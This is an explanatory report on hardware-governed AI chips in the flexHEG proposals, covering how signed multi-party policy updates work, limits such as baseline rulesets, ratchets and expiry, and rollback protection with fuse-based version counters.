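# Limits on policy updates for governed AI chips: ratchets, expiry and rollback protection

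## AI chips whose rules can be updated after sale

AI developers train and run large models on specialised processors, mostly GPUs. Because developers need so many of these chips and so few companies can make them, some researchers see the chips as a convenient place to enforce rules about AI. A governed chip checks a set of rules before it runs a workload (a computing job, such as training a model) and can block it. The rules are stored in a small secure processor beside the chip. In most proposals the rules can change after sale, and the chip accepts a new version if the right parties have signed it.

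The parties that can update the rules could gain a great deal of power over everyone who owns a chip. Designers have therefore suggested limits on those parties that the chip itself would enforce, such as expiry dates, minimum rules that no update can remove, and ratchets that let rules change in only one direction. The main sources on these limits are design proposals, not test results.

The simplest rule in the literature is a cap on the computing used in one training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which each device attaches a receipt to every intermediate result it passes on, recording how many FLOPs went into it. The next device adds its own FLOPs to the total and blocks any operation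 that would take it past the cap.

A single running total of operations can count the same work twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The total would then be 5,000 instead of 3,000. Each device therefore has to keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed, which takes roughly 30 megabytes for a million chips.

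Another candidate rule caps the size of a cluster, the group of chips wired together for one job. If chips encrypt what they send each other, a device can give the decryption keys only to an approved list of chips, so that no others can join. More ambitious rules would make developers run safety tests at intervals during training, or stop a finished model from leaving governed hardware. All of these rules refer to things a chip can measure, which do not include a user's intent. For example, if someone uses a governed chip to search a program for security holes, the chip cannot detect whether they plan to repair the holes or exploit them.

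Rules fixed at the time of sale would become outdated. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable models, so a computation cap that blocks the most capable models this year will later allow equally capable ones. Nobody can specify today the rules that future models will require. The code that checks the rules will also have bugs that someone must be able to fix.

### The flexHEG design

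Most discussion of update limits builds on one proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The concept came from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. A short memo of August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, sketched chips whose firmware (low-level code that runs directly on a device) several parties would renew through periodic broadcast updates. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues gave the first full design in an interim report dated 23 August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

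ARIA then commissioned a three-part series, dated April 2025 and posted to the preprint server arXiv that June. The first part is the overview by Petrie and colleagues, and the second is the technical volume by Petrie and Aarne. The third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses treaties and the states that might sign them.

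Dalrymple originally envisioned chips that would enforce an agreed ruleset without outside help, report nothing to anyone, and accept new rulesets only within limits written into the current one. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible in early versions, for both technical and political reasons.

A flexHEG device seals an AI chip in one enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small secure computer that stores and enforces the rules. In the strongest version of the design, data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor to reach the chip, so it can block the chip by withholding them.

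The enclosure is needed because the owner keeps the chip in their own building and, if they dislike the rules, might try to replace the memory that holds them. If sensors detect drilling or probing, the device erases its secret keys and, in some versions, blows many microscopic fuses so that the chip never runs again. The design keeps this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so nobody can trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne think a nation state could probably still defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per chip that is hard to estimate.

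### One update, step by step

Updates depend on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, then combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. Today's computers can't forge a signature without the private key, but a future quantum computer might, so Petrie and Aarne recommend newer signature schemes that should resist quantum attacks.

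Suppose that five states are the approvers, the parties whose signatures count toward a rule update, and that governed chips refuse any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The five states agree to halve this cap.

1. **Writing.** Engineers working for the approvers write the new cap into the firmware, or into a file of settings that the firmware reads. They publish the source code, so that chip owners can compile it themselves and see that it matches what they are about to install.
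2. **Signing.** Each approver signs the file with its private key. The matching public keys have been inside every guarantee processor since the factory assembled it.
3. **Delivery.** The owner of a data centre downloads the file, or carries it in on a drive if the site has no internet connection. The channel does not have to be trustworthy, because any change to the file on the way would spoil the signatures.
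4. **Checking.** The guarantee processor computes the file's hash and goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips signers who are not on its list, and skips a signer it has already counted. It tests each remaining signature against the stored public key, and accepts the file once the number of good signatures reaches a preset threshold.
5. **Taking effect.** The device starts up on the new firmware, and from then on it refuses runs above the new cap.

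The last step depends on Secure Boot, a feature of many existing devices that checks the firmware's signature each time the device starts, before any firmware runs. Without it, an owner could skip the update process and write their own firmware directly into memory. Attackers have defeated Secure Boot by disturbing the chip's voltage during the check so that an invalid signature passes, and designers now often repeat the check to catch such glitches. Secure Boot alone would also accept older firmware, because its signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this by separately checking the version number.

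People outside the data centre cannot see whether the owner carried out step 3, but they can find out through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of which firmware and policy it is running. A policy here means a ruleset together with its version number and expiry date. The chip signs with its own private key, stored in protected hardware, and anyone with the matching public key can check the statement. The enclosure erases the keys when it detects tampering so that the chip can no longer sign valid attestations. Nvidia's confidential computing, a security feature for its data-centre GPUs, already offers a form of attestation.

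If the chips are needed only for attestation, owners can install updates when they like, because each attestation shows which version of the rules applies. But if the approvers want every chip to obey a new cap, an owner who prefers the old one can choose not to install the update. Petrie and Aarne therefore describe chips that stop working unless they periodically receive a new signed permission, with three months as the usual example. The permission can require a minimum firmware version.

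### Who has to sign

On an ordinary phone or laptop, the manufacturer alone signs firmware. The same arrangement for governed AI chips would put every such chip in the world under the control of one company and whichever government has jurisdiction over it. The flexHEG proposal would divide this power among several approvers by requiring a quorum, meaning that at least k of n approvers must sign.

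The threshold k determines how many approvers it takes to block an update. With five approvers and k set at five, any one of them can stop a change. With k at three, any three can impose a rule on the other two, and blocking a rule takes three refusals. In general, an update fails if at least n − k + 1 approvers refuse. A high threshold also protects against theft, because a thief needs k private keys to forge an update. But if all five must sign and one state loses its key, nobody can change the rules. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues lists stolen and deleted keys among the open research questions.

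For treaties, Aarne and Petrie start from the strictest setting, in which the approvers are major states or blocs and all of them must sign each change. A state with large stakes in AI has good reason to want this veto, because its companies, and perhaps parts of its military, would rely on chips that enforce whatever rules the approvers sign. Without a veto, a coalition of rivals could outvote it and write rules that hurt it in particular.

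The veto also lets a state keep rules it likes. A government that agreed to slow its own AI programme in return for a cap on everyone else's can refuse to sign an update that removes the cap. Aarne and Petrie emphasize how long this protection lasts. A state that is strong militarily but falling behind in AI might be tempted to use its military strength while it still has it, and a veto that outlasts its decline gives it less reason to do so.

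The drawback is that new rules appear only when even the least concerned approver agrees that the danger is real. Each extra approver makes this problem worse and slows agreement in a field that moves fast. Smaller states, which would have no key of their own, might see little reason to join. One suggested remedy is to let them act together as a single approver.

In a worse scenario, one state secretly finds a way to free a large number of its chips from the rules, then withholds its signature from every proposed change while the other states stay bound. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states. Requiring fewer signatures would remove the cheating state's power to block changes, but also the protection that made the veto attractive.

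The number of signatures an update needs can depend on what it changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority to rewrite the whole system and a smaller majority to change a single setting within a range fixed beforehand. For example, halving a cap might need three signatures, and replacing the code that counts FLOP might need four.

### What exists so far

Commercial products already include much of the machinery in the five steps, such as signed firmware, Secure Boot and attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of such mechanisms, cites a RAND analysis which found that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for FLOP and for traffic between chips, which designers could adapt to enforce a limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Keyfort, a 2026 research system that adds secure timekeeping and secure updates to an existing protected environment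 for running code.

The August 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, said that a concentrated effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It described a proof of concept already under way, which used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, most of that for the AI processor, and was not intended to meet the full security requirements. The 2025 technical volume by Petrie and Aarne mentions a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. It also lays out a roadmap, at $10 million to $100 million, for what was still missing, including a tamper-evident enclosure, an open-source guarantee processor and software that automatically checks workloads against rules.

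The 2026 literature still describes the full design as a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls on-chip metering, including flexHEG, the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to spread widely enough. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne similarly estimated that chips with governance features built into the chip itself would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* is more optimistic about existing security features, which it says already provide part of the needed governance, but it too says that full governance inside the chip is not yet available for most hardware.

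The case for multi-party updates rests on design reasoning. The cryptography is well understood, but it is much less clear how five rival governments would look after their keys for ten years or recover from a faulty update they had all signed.

### The remote-control problem

Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for the check in step 4 takes in the file, the signatures, the list of approvers and the threshold k, and returns "true" once k signatures are valid. It does not examine the rules inside the file, so a properly signed update would pass even if it halved the cap, set it to zero or made the chip report its owner's work to a government. If the chip also stops running without regular renewal, the owner cannot decline the update. This is the remote-control problem, in which the channel that keeps the rules current also lets its signers impose any rule they like.

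In 2024, Petrie and colleagues, who worked on the design of such chips, worried that users might have to install arbitrarily restrictive rules. In their 2025 overview, they acknowledged that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents that relies on licensed chips, states that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority.

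Loosening the rules is also a danger. The same signatures that can tighten a cap can remove it, and a state that had held back its own AI programme because it trusted the cap would lose that guarantee. The design also lets an update change who approves later updates. Under a three-of-five rule, three approvers could sign an update that removes the other two, and every chip that installed it would then ignore them.

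Two of flexHEG's main safety features do not protect owners from hostile update signers. Open-source code lets an owner confirm what the chip does today, but reveals little about what the next update will make it do. The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from tampering with the rules, so the better it works, the fewer options the owner has if the signers turn hostile.

Quorums help more, and Aarne and Petrie rely on them heavily. If several rival states must all approve an update, none of them can easily use the system for its own ends. But this protection lasts only as long as the approvers stay rivals. They might all want the same bad rule, such as one that favours countries with keys over those without, or one state might become strong enough to pressure the others. Chip owners have no vote in either case, because they hold no key.

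Another option is to give up forced updates. Petrie and colleagues end up thinking that the best way to keep the spirit of the original vision is to use the chips only for verification, perhaps with commitments that owners choose to make for a fixed period. Governments would then gain little new power. They also couldn't prevent violations, since an owner could break a rule and accept the consequences of being discovered. Aarne and Petrie add that governments that come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons will impose oversight anyway, probably of a cruder kind. That may well be right, but it is an argument for flexHEG over the alternatives and doesn't protect owners from the signers.

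The chip must still reject some updates even when every signature on them is valid. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could do this by evaluating the content of the rules. The chip would need a formal language precise enough to define a "kill switch", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. Cruder limits require much less of the hardware, since a chip can compare two version numbers or read a clock without interpreting the rules.

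## What it means to limit a validly signed update

Before a governed chip installs an update, it has to check who signed the update, which is called authorisation. The chip can also have limits, which are rules that make it check what the update would do and refuse certain changes no matter who signed them.

Most published safeguards concern authorisation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that several governments must approve any decision to slow chips remotely, withdraw a licence or block chips outside a region. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small licence-checking circuits across an AI chip, and suggests that several independent bodies might have to agree before the chip may run. Both ideas make abuse harder to organise, but neither restricts what the parties can do once they agree.

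### When the quorum itself is the problem

Suppose five states hold keys and any three can approve an update. To pressure a fourth state that leads in AI to share its technology, three of them sign an update that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly in that state. Aarne and Petrie give this kind of rule as an example of what a controlling share of votes could do.

A chip that requires three valid signatures will install an update whether they come from three states that sincerely believe the model is dangerous or from a thief who has stolen three keys. The signatures are the same in both cases and don't show why someone signed, so the chip cannot distinguish an honest quorum from a captured one by counting them.

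A veto would protect the fourth state, but not a company whose own government had agreed to the rule. Aarne and Petrie think some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote for themselves, but most chip owners would not.

A limit instead restricts the content of the update. If every chip always permits work on small clusters, the three colluding states can slow the fourth state's largest data centres but can't restrict a university running a handful of chips. Even an update signed by all five states couldn't restrict the university.

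Some people might want a majority to be able to overrule a single state, for instance to stop it from gaining too much power through AI. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could accept this if they were uncertain which of them would be overruled. Limits on updates make the arrangement easier to accept because they cap how much the outvoted state can lose.

Limits can't replace authorisation. A chip that checked only the limits would install any update within them from anyone, including an owner who wrote a looser cap for their own chips.

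### A model of the chip's decision

The chip stores a ruleset, an expiry date, a list of approvers with a threshold k, and a monotonic counter, which is a number that the hardware allows to rise but never to fall. An update U brings a new ruleset with its own version number and expiry date, and sometimes a new list of approvers. The chip then applies this test:

accept(U) = (at least k approvers validly signed U) **and** L₁(U) **and** L₂(U) **and** … **and** Lₘ(U)

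Each L is a limit, a condition that the update either meets or fails. The update must meet every condition, so extra signatures can't make up for a failed limit. Petrie and Aarne's published pseudocode contains only the signature condition.

A safeguard is a limit if it would block an update even when every approver had signed it. A rule that requires more signatures for bigger changes is a form of authorisation, not a limit, because a large enough group can still make any change.

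Take a chip that is running version 7 of the rules, with a counter at 7, five approvers and k set at three. It has two limits. It refuses versions older than its counter, and it keeps a baseline ruleset, a fixed minimum set of rules to which the owner may always revert. Here is how it would treat five updates:

| Update | Signatures | What the chip does |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8, halves the computation cap | 3 | Installs it |
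| Version 8, halves the computation cap | 2 | Refuses it, for lack of signatures |
| Version 6, restores an older and higher cap | 5 | Refuses it, because 6 is below the counter |
| Version 8, deletes the baseline ruleset | 5 | Refuses it, because no update may remove the baseline |
| Version 8, forbids all work but leaves the baseline alone | 3 | Installs it, and the owner can revert to the baseline |

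In the last row, the limit applies after installation. The approvers could sign a very harsh rule, but they could not force the owner to follow it.

A limit also has to withstand a two-step attack. Petrie and Aarne let an update change how the chip accepts later updates. If the limits are in the same rewritable code, the chip will accept version 8, which only deletes a limit, and then version 9, which does what that limit used to forbid. The limits therefore have to be in logic that ordinary updates can't rewrite.

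This definition excludes some things that look like limits, such as the update lifetimes in the basic configuration that Aarne and Petrie propose. Each update specifies its own lifetime, for example three months. The signers choose that number and can change it in the next update, so it constrains the owner more than the signers. It would limit the signers if the chip had a built-in maximum, say one year, and rejected any restriction meant to last longer.

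The limits that designers have proposed constrain five different things:

- **Version order.** The chip refuses rules older than the ones it has already accepted. Some existing devices do this for firmware.
- **Duration.** A policy stops having effect after a certain date. The chip needs a clock that its owner can't turn back.
- **The minimum that always remains permitted.** Some work stays available whatever the approvers sign, as with the baseline ruleset.
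- **Direction of change.** Under a ratchet, updates can only loosen the rules, or only tighten them. The chip has to judge which of two rulesets is stricter, which is easy for two caps and much harder for two safety tests.
- **The power to change the limits.** An entrenched limit is one that the approvers of ordinary updates have no power to remove.

### Five properties of unlimited remote control

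Anyone who can update a device has some remote control over it, and most people accept this with their phones. Control over AI chips becomes unlimited when its holder can single out one owner, act secretly and immediately, take action of any severity, and leave the owner no way to undo or escape it. A limit can remove one of these powers without removing the others.

A ruleset would generally be the same for everyone, so Petrie and colleagues argue that whoever writes it can't easily aim it at a particular owner. A chip could partly prevent such targeting by refusing any rule that names individual devices. But the three colluding states in the earlier example didn't need to name anyone, because they could describe a chip that one state used. Aarne and Petrie see no clear mechanism that would keep rules fully neutral, except possibly restrictions on the content of future rules, which are hard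 to write precisely.

Publishing an update's source code doesn't rule out a second, secret update. Petrie and Aarne think that proving an approver had not signed something would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key.

The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a message telling it to stop, so the authority has to wait for the current permission to run out. If permissions last three months and chips renew them on staggered dates, the average wait is about six weeks. Shorter permissions let approvers fix dangerous gaps sooner, but they also let a hostile approver act sooner.

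A baseline ruleset limits how severe an update's restrictions can be by guaranteeing that the owner can still do certain work. How much this protects the owner depends on what work the baseline allows.

The approvers can reverse a bad rule by signing another update, but this doesn't help an owner whose opponents are the approvers. Rollback protection also prevents that owner from reinstalling the earlier rules. States that can make their own chips could still escape the rules, though more slowly, by producing chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie point out that states could deliberately spread the supply chain so that none could do this alone, and that no single state now has a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

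In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues suggested a milder form of pressure, in which up-to-date chips would not cooperate with outdated ones, for instance by not sending them certain frontier models. An owner could then keep the old rules but would lose access to those models. Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether this would persuade enough owners to update.

### General rules, withheld licences and region locks

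Some mechanisms let an authority decide case by case which chips may run. Petrie and colleagues call these discretionary enforcement mechanisms, and contrast them with general rules that every chip applies to itself. An operating licence, a signed and time-limited permission to run, can work this way if the authority issues it separately for each device. A region lock makes a chip shut down or restrict itself unless it can confirm it is near an approved landmark server. The chip or the server times a message's round trip, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the two are close.

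| Can the holder of the power… | General rule for all chips | Licence withheld from one device | Region lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| single out one owner? | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes, if the server can identify the chip or the owner is alone in the region |
| act in secret? | Not easily, since every owner receives the rule | Yes, from everyone but the owner | Partly, since a silent server may look like a fault |
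| act at once? | No, the current policy has to expire | No, the current licence has to expire | At the next required check |
| impose any severity? | Yes, unless there is a baseline | Yes, if all work needs a licence | Yes, if the chip shuts down completely |
| prevent escape? | Yes, unless there is a baseline | Yes, unless another authority can issue the licence | Less easily, since the owner may be able to move the chips |

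A general rule can therefore still be extremely harsh. Owners' main protection is that the approvers have to treat many others the same way, including companies in their own countries. This protection is weaker when those companies don't do the kind of work the rule restricts.

Withholding a licence comes closest to unlimited control. It leaves no signed document for a court or a journalist to examine, because the authority has done nothing. A licence is good proof that an authority issued it, but Petrie and colleagues note that proving the absence of a licence is technically harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design in which the chip sends out random numbers and waits for a signed reply, so the authority approves each chip separately, even if it means to treat them all alike.

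Authorities have legitimate reasons for wanting this power. For example, a chip can't detect that its owner failed an audit. Aarne and Petrie also describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government says it has lost some chips but may have moved them to a secret data centre. If other states could confirm that nobody was issuing licences for those chips, they would have less reason to worry.

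Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a device running, so it would stop only if all of them refused. Requiring few signatures protects the owner when signatures grant permission, while requiring many does so when they impose restrictions. But this is still a rule about who signs, and it doesn't protect the owner if all the states refuse together.

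The region lock depends heavily on whether a chip's messages to the servers identify it. Aarne and Petrie say that the lock gives the server operator some discretion over places without letting them discriminate among devices. Petrie and colleagues point out that this fails if the messages identify the chip, because the server can then ignore that chip. They propose anonymous messages, but add that the operator could refuse to answer anyone who stays anonymous. Letting chips use landmark servers run by several states would help. Even with anonymous messages, a server that covers a single data centre gives its operator control over a single owner.

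Withholding a licence or switching off a landmark does not require an update, so if the mechanism is already on the chip, a limit that only screens updates will not stop anyone from using it. An update can also introduce the mechanism. For example, a new rule that every chip must obtain its own monthly licence applies to all chips equally, but it lets the authority shut down chips one at a time. A limit meant to prevent targeted shutdowns has to block that update too.

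### Limits compared with promises

Approvers could instead promise not to abuse their power. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues proposed clear legal, perhaps even constitutional, limits on the rules governments could put on chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that participating states commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security.

Suppose the five states have a treaty that forbids them to shut down each other's chips, and three of them break it by signing an update that disables the fourth state's chips. The legal argument begins only after those chips stop working, and the fourth state's constitution doesn't bind the other three. If the chips rejected such an update, nobody would need to detect the violation or win a case.

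Promises do have important advantages over hardware limits. They can depend on matters no chip can check, such as an update's purpose or whether a threat is genuine. Courts and negotiators can reinterpret a badly written promise, while a mistake in permanent logic stays on every chip that contains it. A hardware limit also protects owners only if the chip actually contains it and has no hidden way around it.

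Approvers would first have to agree to these limits. Petrie and colleagues doubt that people with the power to set rules would restrict themselves, even if the technology allowed it. Approvers might still agree because other states could otherwise refuse to use the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an observation by the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim that a remote off-switch could deter widespread use even among allies. Buyers therefore have the most leverage before the chips leave the factory. Once a country's data centres depend on the chips, the approvers have much less reason to accept limits.

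## Rollback protection and the refusal of older rules

Approvers have their own reasons to want rollback protection. It mostly restricts the chip's owner, who could otherwise undo almost any update.

Suppose version 6 of a policy capped training runs at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and version 7 lowered the cap to 10^26. The signatures on version 6 would still be valid, so an owner who kept a copy of the file could reinstall it and get the higher cap back. Reinstalling version 6 would also bring back any bugs that version 7 fixed, such as a miscount of the FLOP in certain kinds of work, which the owner could then exploit.

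Hackers already roll back firmware on ordinary equipment. *Firmware Update Rollbacks Allowed*, an entry in the threat catalogue of the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes how the China-linked group BlackTech installed older firmware on Cisco devices to exploit old vulnerabilities and insert its own code. The entry also mentions flaws in a Diebold Nixdorf device that let an attacker bypass its rollback protection. In a draft of its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the American standards agency NIST required update mechanisms to be able to prevent unauthorised returns to an earlier, authentic version with a security weakness.

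The owner of a device is the victim in most rollback attacks, but the owner of a governed chip may want the old version.

### How the check works

The approvers write a version number into the file before they sign it, so an owner can't change the number without invalidating the signatures. At every start-up, the guarantee processor checks the signatures and compares the file's version number with the monotonic counter, which consists of one-time fuses or protected memory. If the file's number is lower, the chip refuses to run the file.

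This comparison has to happen at every start-up, like the signature check in Secure Boot, in case an owner bypasses the update process. The *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* from CHIPS Alliance, a group that develops open-source chip designs, describes a design that compares the numbers when an update arrives and again when the device starts. The specification is for Caliptra, a security component for data-centre processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governed chips might use Caliptra directly, or a similar open-source project called OpenTitan.

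Here is how a governed chip would treat three files that all have valid signatures, before and after its counter rises from 7 to 8:

| File | Counter at 7 | Counter at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 6, cap of 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Version 7, cap of 10^26 FLOP | Runs it | Refuses it |
| Version 8, cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Runs it, and can then raise the counter to 8 | Runs it |

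A chip whose counter is at 7 must accept version 7, or it could not restart on the version it is already using. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection as accepting only numbers greater than the stored value, which, taken literally, would prevent this. Existing designs also accept an equal number. OpenTitan's *Software APIs* describes a check that the file's security version is at least the required minimum, and Microchip's product documentation, *Anti-Rollback*, gives the same rule.

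When a chip accepts a file with the same number as its current one, the approvers must never reuse a number. If they signed two different files numbered 8, the chip would run either, and the owner could switch between them.

These documents describe how the designs should work, but not how many products use the rollback check. On Microchip's processors the check is optional, and the customer has to write each new minimum version into one-time programmable memory. Governed chips would have to raise the minimum without relying on the owner.

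### When to raise the counter

After installing version 8, the owner can still return to version 7 until the counter rises to 8. Designers have a good reason to delay raising it, because the owner will want version 7 back if version 8 crashes. A natural compromise is to raise the counter only after version 8 has run successfully, but designs differ in what counts as success.

MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections* describes two ways to raise the counter. The device can raise it automatically once the new file has loaded and passed its security checks. Attackers then have no chance to return to the old version, but the checks only establish that the file is genuine and intact, and it may still be faulty. Alternatively, the device can wait for a secure message that a management service sends after finding no faults in the new version. This lets the owner try version 8 and return to version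 7 if necessary. However, the old version stays available until the message arrives, and an attacker who blocks the message could keep the device from ever starting normal operation.

Waiting for a message before raising the counter works poorly for governed chips. If the chip kept working in the meantime, the owner could block the message and choose between versions 7 and 8 indefinitely. A fixed trial period would be safer. For example, the chip could allow a return to version 7 for two weeks and then raise the counter without a message, though it would need a clock that the owner couldn't stop.

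Caliptra raises the counter as soon as it has authenticated the new file, before any rewritable code runs, so an attacker who takes over the running firmware can't raise it. MITRE explains that an attacker who could raise the counter at will could make the device inoperable, because no existing file would have a high enough number.

For some components, CHIPS Alliance separates a file's version number from the minimum version the chip should enforce afterwards. A release might be version 10 but set the minimum at 7, so the owner can still return to version 7, 8 or 9. Once the signers are satisfied with version 10, they can publish another release that raises the minimum.

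This flexibility would create a gap in attestation. CHIPS Alliance uses the running version for attestation, and a governed chip that reported only that version could truthfully attest to version 10 and then restart on version 7. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could attest to the latest update, then secretly roll back and break the current rules. To rule this out, a rival state would need to see the minimum version the chip enforces as well as the version it is running.

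### How many times the counter can rise

A one-time fuse starts as a 0 and can become a 1, but it can never change back. Attackers therefore can't lower a counter made of fuses, even if they control all the software on the device. For the same reason, the counter can increase only a fixed number of times.

Ordinary binary numbers don't work well with fuses, because going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) would require three fuses to change from 1 back to 0, which blown fuses can't do. CHIPS Alliance instead requires an encoding that uses one more fuse for each increment, so a counter at 7 has seven blown fuses and a counter at 8 has eight. If the power fails while the chip is blowing a fuse, the count can't go down, and the chip tries again at the next start-up.

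Caliptra has 128 such bits for its main firmware, which allows 128 increments. The counter would last about 10.7 years if the approvers raised it every month, or about 2.5 years if they raised it every week.

Other counters allow far fewer increments. For its newer counters, CHIPS Alliance recommends storing each bit in three fuses. A fuse that fails is much more likely to read 0 than 1, so the chip can treat the bit as blown if any of the three reads 1. With 128 physical fuses, this would leave 42 increments. The sample configuration in the specification gives individual components 8.

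| Increments available | Raised every three months | Raised monthly | Raised weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32 years | 10.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 42 | 10.5 years | 3.5 years | About 10 months |
| 8 | 2 years | 8 months | 8 weeks |

Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a chip generation stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. A counter with 128 increments would last that long if it were incremented monthly, but not if it were incremented weekly. Chips may also keep doing less demanding work for years afterwards.

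When the fuses run out, the chip still enforces the highest number it has recorded but can't record a higher one. Later versions would all have to share that number, so the owner could switch freely among them and undo the newest updates, which matter most to the approvers.

CHIPS Alliance expects this to be rare, because signers can release new versions without raising the minimum. OpenTitan's *Manifest Format* similarly gives each file a security version for rollback protection, separate from its ordinary version numbers. Approvers could save fuses by raising the counter only when they tighten a rule or fix a security flaw. They wouldn't need to raise it after loosening a cap, because letting owners return to the stricter one would do no harm.

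A careless or hostile signer could also use up the fuses quickly, because comparing two numbers doesn't limit how far the counter can jump. A single signed file numbered 128 could blow every remaining fuse. Caliptra's design includes a separate maximum for one of its version numbers, which would block any jump past it.

Rewritable protected memory would avoid the budget problem. But only the surrounding circuits would stop the counter from being lowered, so an attacker who defeated them could reset it.

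Caliptra also has a one-bit fuse, intended for development and manufacturing, that turns off rollback protection. CHIPS Alliance says it should never be set on a production device. A governed chip would need to leave this fuse out or make it impossible to blow after manufacture, since an owner who blew it could run any older version.

### A higher number can mean looser rules

A version counter orders policies by number, regardless of their content. The approvers might halve the cap in version 8 and then raise it twentyfold to 10^27 FLOP in version 9. The chip would accept both because each has a higher number than the version before it.

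The approvers can also bring back old rules under a new version number. MITRE points out that vendors can return to a previous version by repackaging it this way. If enough approvers signed a copy of version 6 labelled version 9, every chip would accept the cap it had refused under the old number.

The counter therefore gives limited reassurance to a state that relies on the halved cap. Other states' chips can't return to the old cap without a new update, but the approvers can still sign one. Preventing that would take a ratchet, which compares the rules themselves. The counter gives owners even less reassurance, because it lets the approvers tighten the rules as often as they like.

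If owners have the right to revert to a baseline ruleset, the chip has to accept that ruleset even if its version number is below the counter's minimum.

### Chips that never receive the new version

The chip can compare a file's version with its own counter, but it can't detect whether a newer version has been released. If an owner never installs version 8, the counter stays at 7 and the chip continues to accept version 7. Keeping a device on an old version by withholding newer ones is called a freeze attack. In a rollback attack, the attacker returns a device to an older version after it has moved to a newer one.

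A freeze attack on an ordinary device requires an outsider to block updates from reaching the owner, but the owner of a governed chip can carry one out by not downloading them. Proposals for governed chips therefore combine rollback protection with expiry dates, so that a chip that is not updated eventually loses its permission to run.

Rollback protection can give each state some reason to be the last to install an update. Suppose five states sign version 8, which halves the cap to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Four install it promptly, and their counters rise to 8. The fifth waits, so its chips can still train models at the old cap of 10^26 FLOP, and the other four can't go back to version 7 to match it. Aarne and Petrie describe this problem, in which the last state to install an update is for a time the only one able to break the new rules.

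Dropping rollback protection would not solve this, because any of the five states could then install version 8, attest to it and secretly return to version 7. Each would have to worry that the others had done so, and any state that had could deny it until someone demanded a new attestation.

Attestation helps with delay because the fifth state has to show which version its chips are running, but it can't cover chips the state claims to have lost. The states could also install version 8 in small batches, with each state waiting for the others' attestations before starting its next batch. No state would then get very far ahead, but the update would take longer to reach every chip, which is a serious drawback if it responds to an urgent danger.

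Physical attacks that make a chip accept an invalid signature would also defeat the counter, because a forged file can carry any version number.

### Recovering from a faulty update

Once the counter reads 8, the owner can't return to version 7, even if version 8 works badly. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that nobody can undo a mistaken increase, and that recovery requires a new release with a number at least as high as the new minimum. Engineers could relabel the working version 7 code as version 9 and ask the approvers to sign it.

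The manufacturer of an ordinary device can issue a repair alone, but on governed chips a repair needs as many signatures as any other update. Suppose version 8 has a bug that slows down a type of chip used mainly in one state. Rival states may be slow to sign the repair and could ask for concessions in return, even if the bug was an accident.

Recovery is harder if the fault is in the update process itself. If version 8 can't check signatures properly, the chip may never accept version 9. NIST's draft requires the part of a device that handles updates to stay working, or to be recoverable after a restart, even if the power fails during an update. Caliptra keeps the code that blows the fuses in read-only memory, where a bad update can't damage it. But read-only code can't be repaired, as NIST notes, so a bug in this code would last as long as the chip.

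A second stored copy of the firmware helps with some failures. In OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the device has two slots for an early stage of its firmware and first tries the one with the higher security version. If that file fails its signature check, the device tries the other. A chip could therefore still boot if its copy of version 8 became corrupted, as long as its counter had not yet risen past the older file's security version. The second copy wouldn't help if the approvers had mistakenly signed firmware with a bug, because the signature would still be valid.

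For ordinary devices, NIST's draft also allows someone who is physically present to install an earlier version. This makes sense when the danger comes from remote hackers. On a governed chip it would defeat the purpose of rollback protection, because the owner is physically present and may be the person the counter has to stop.

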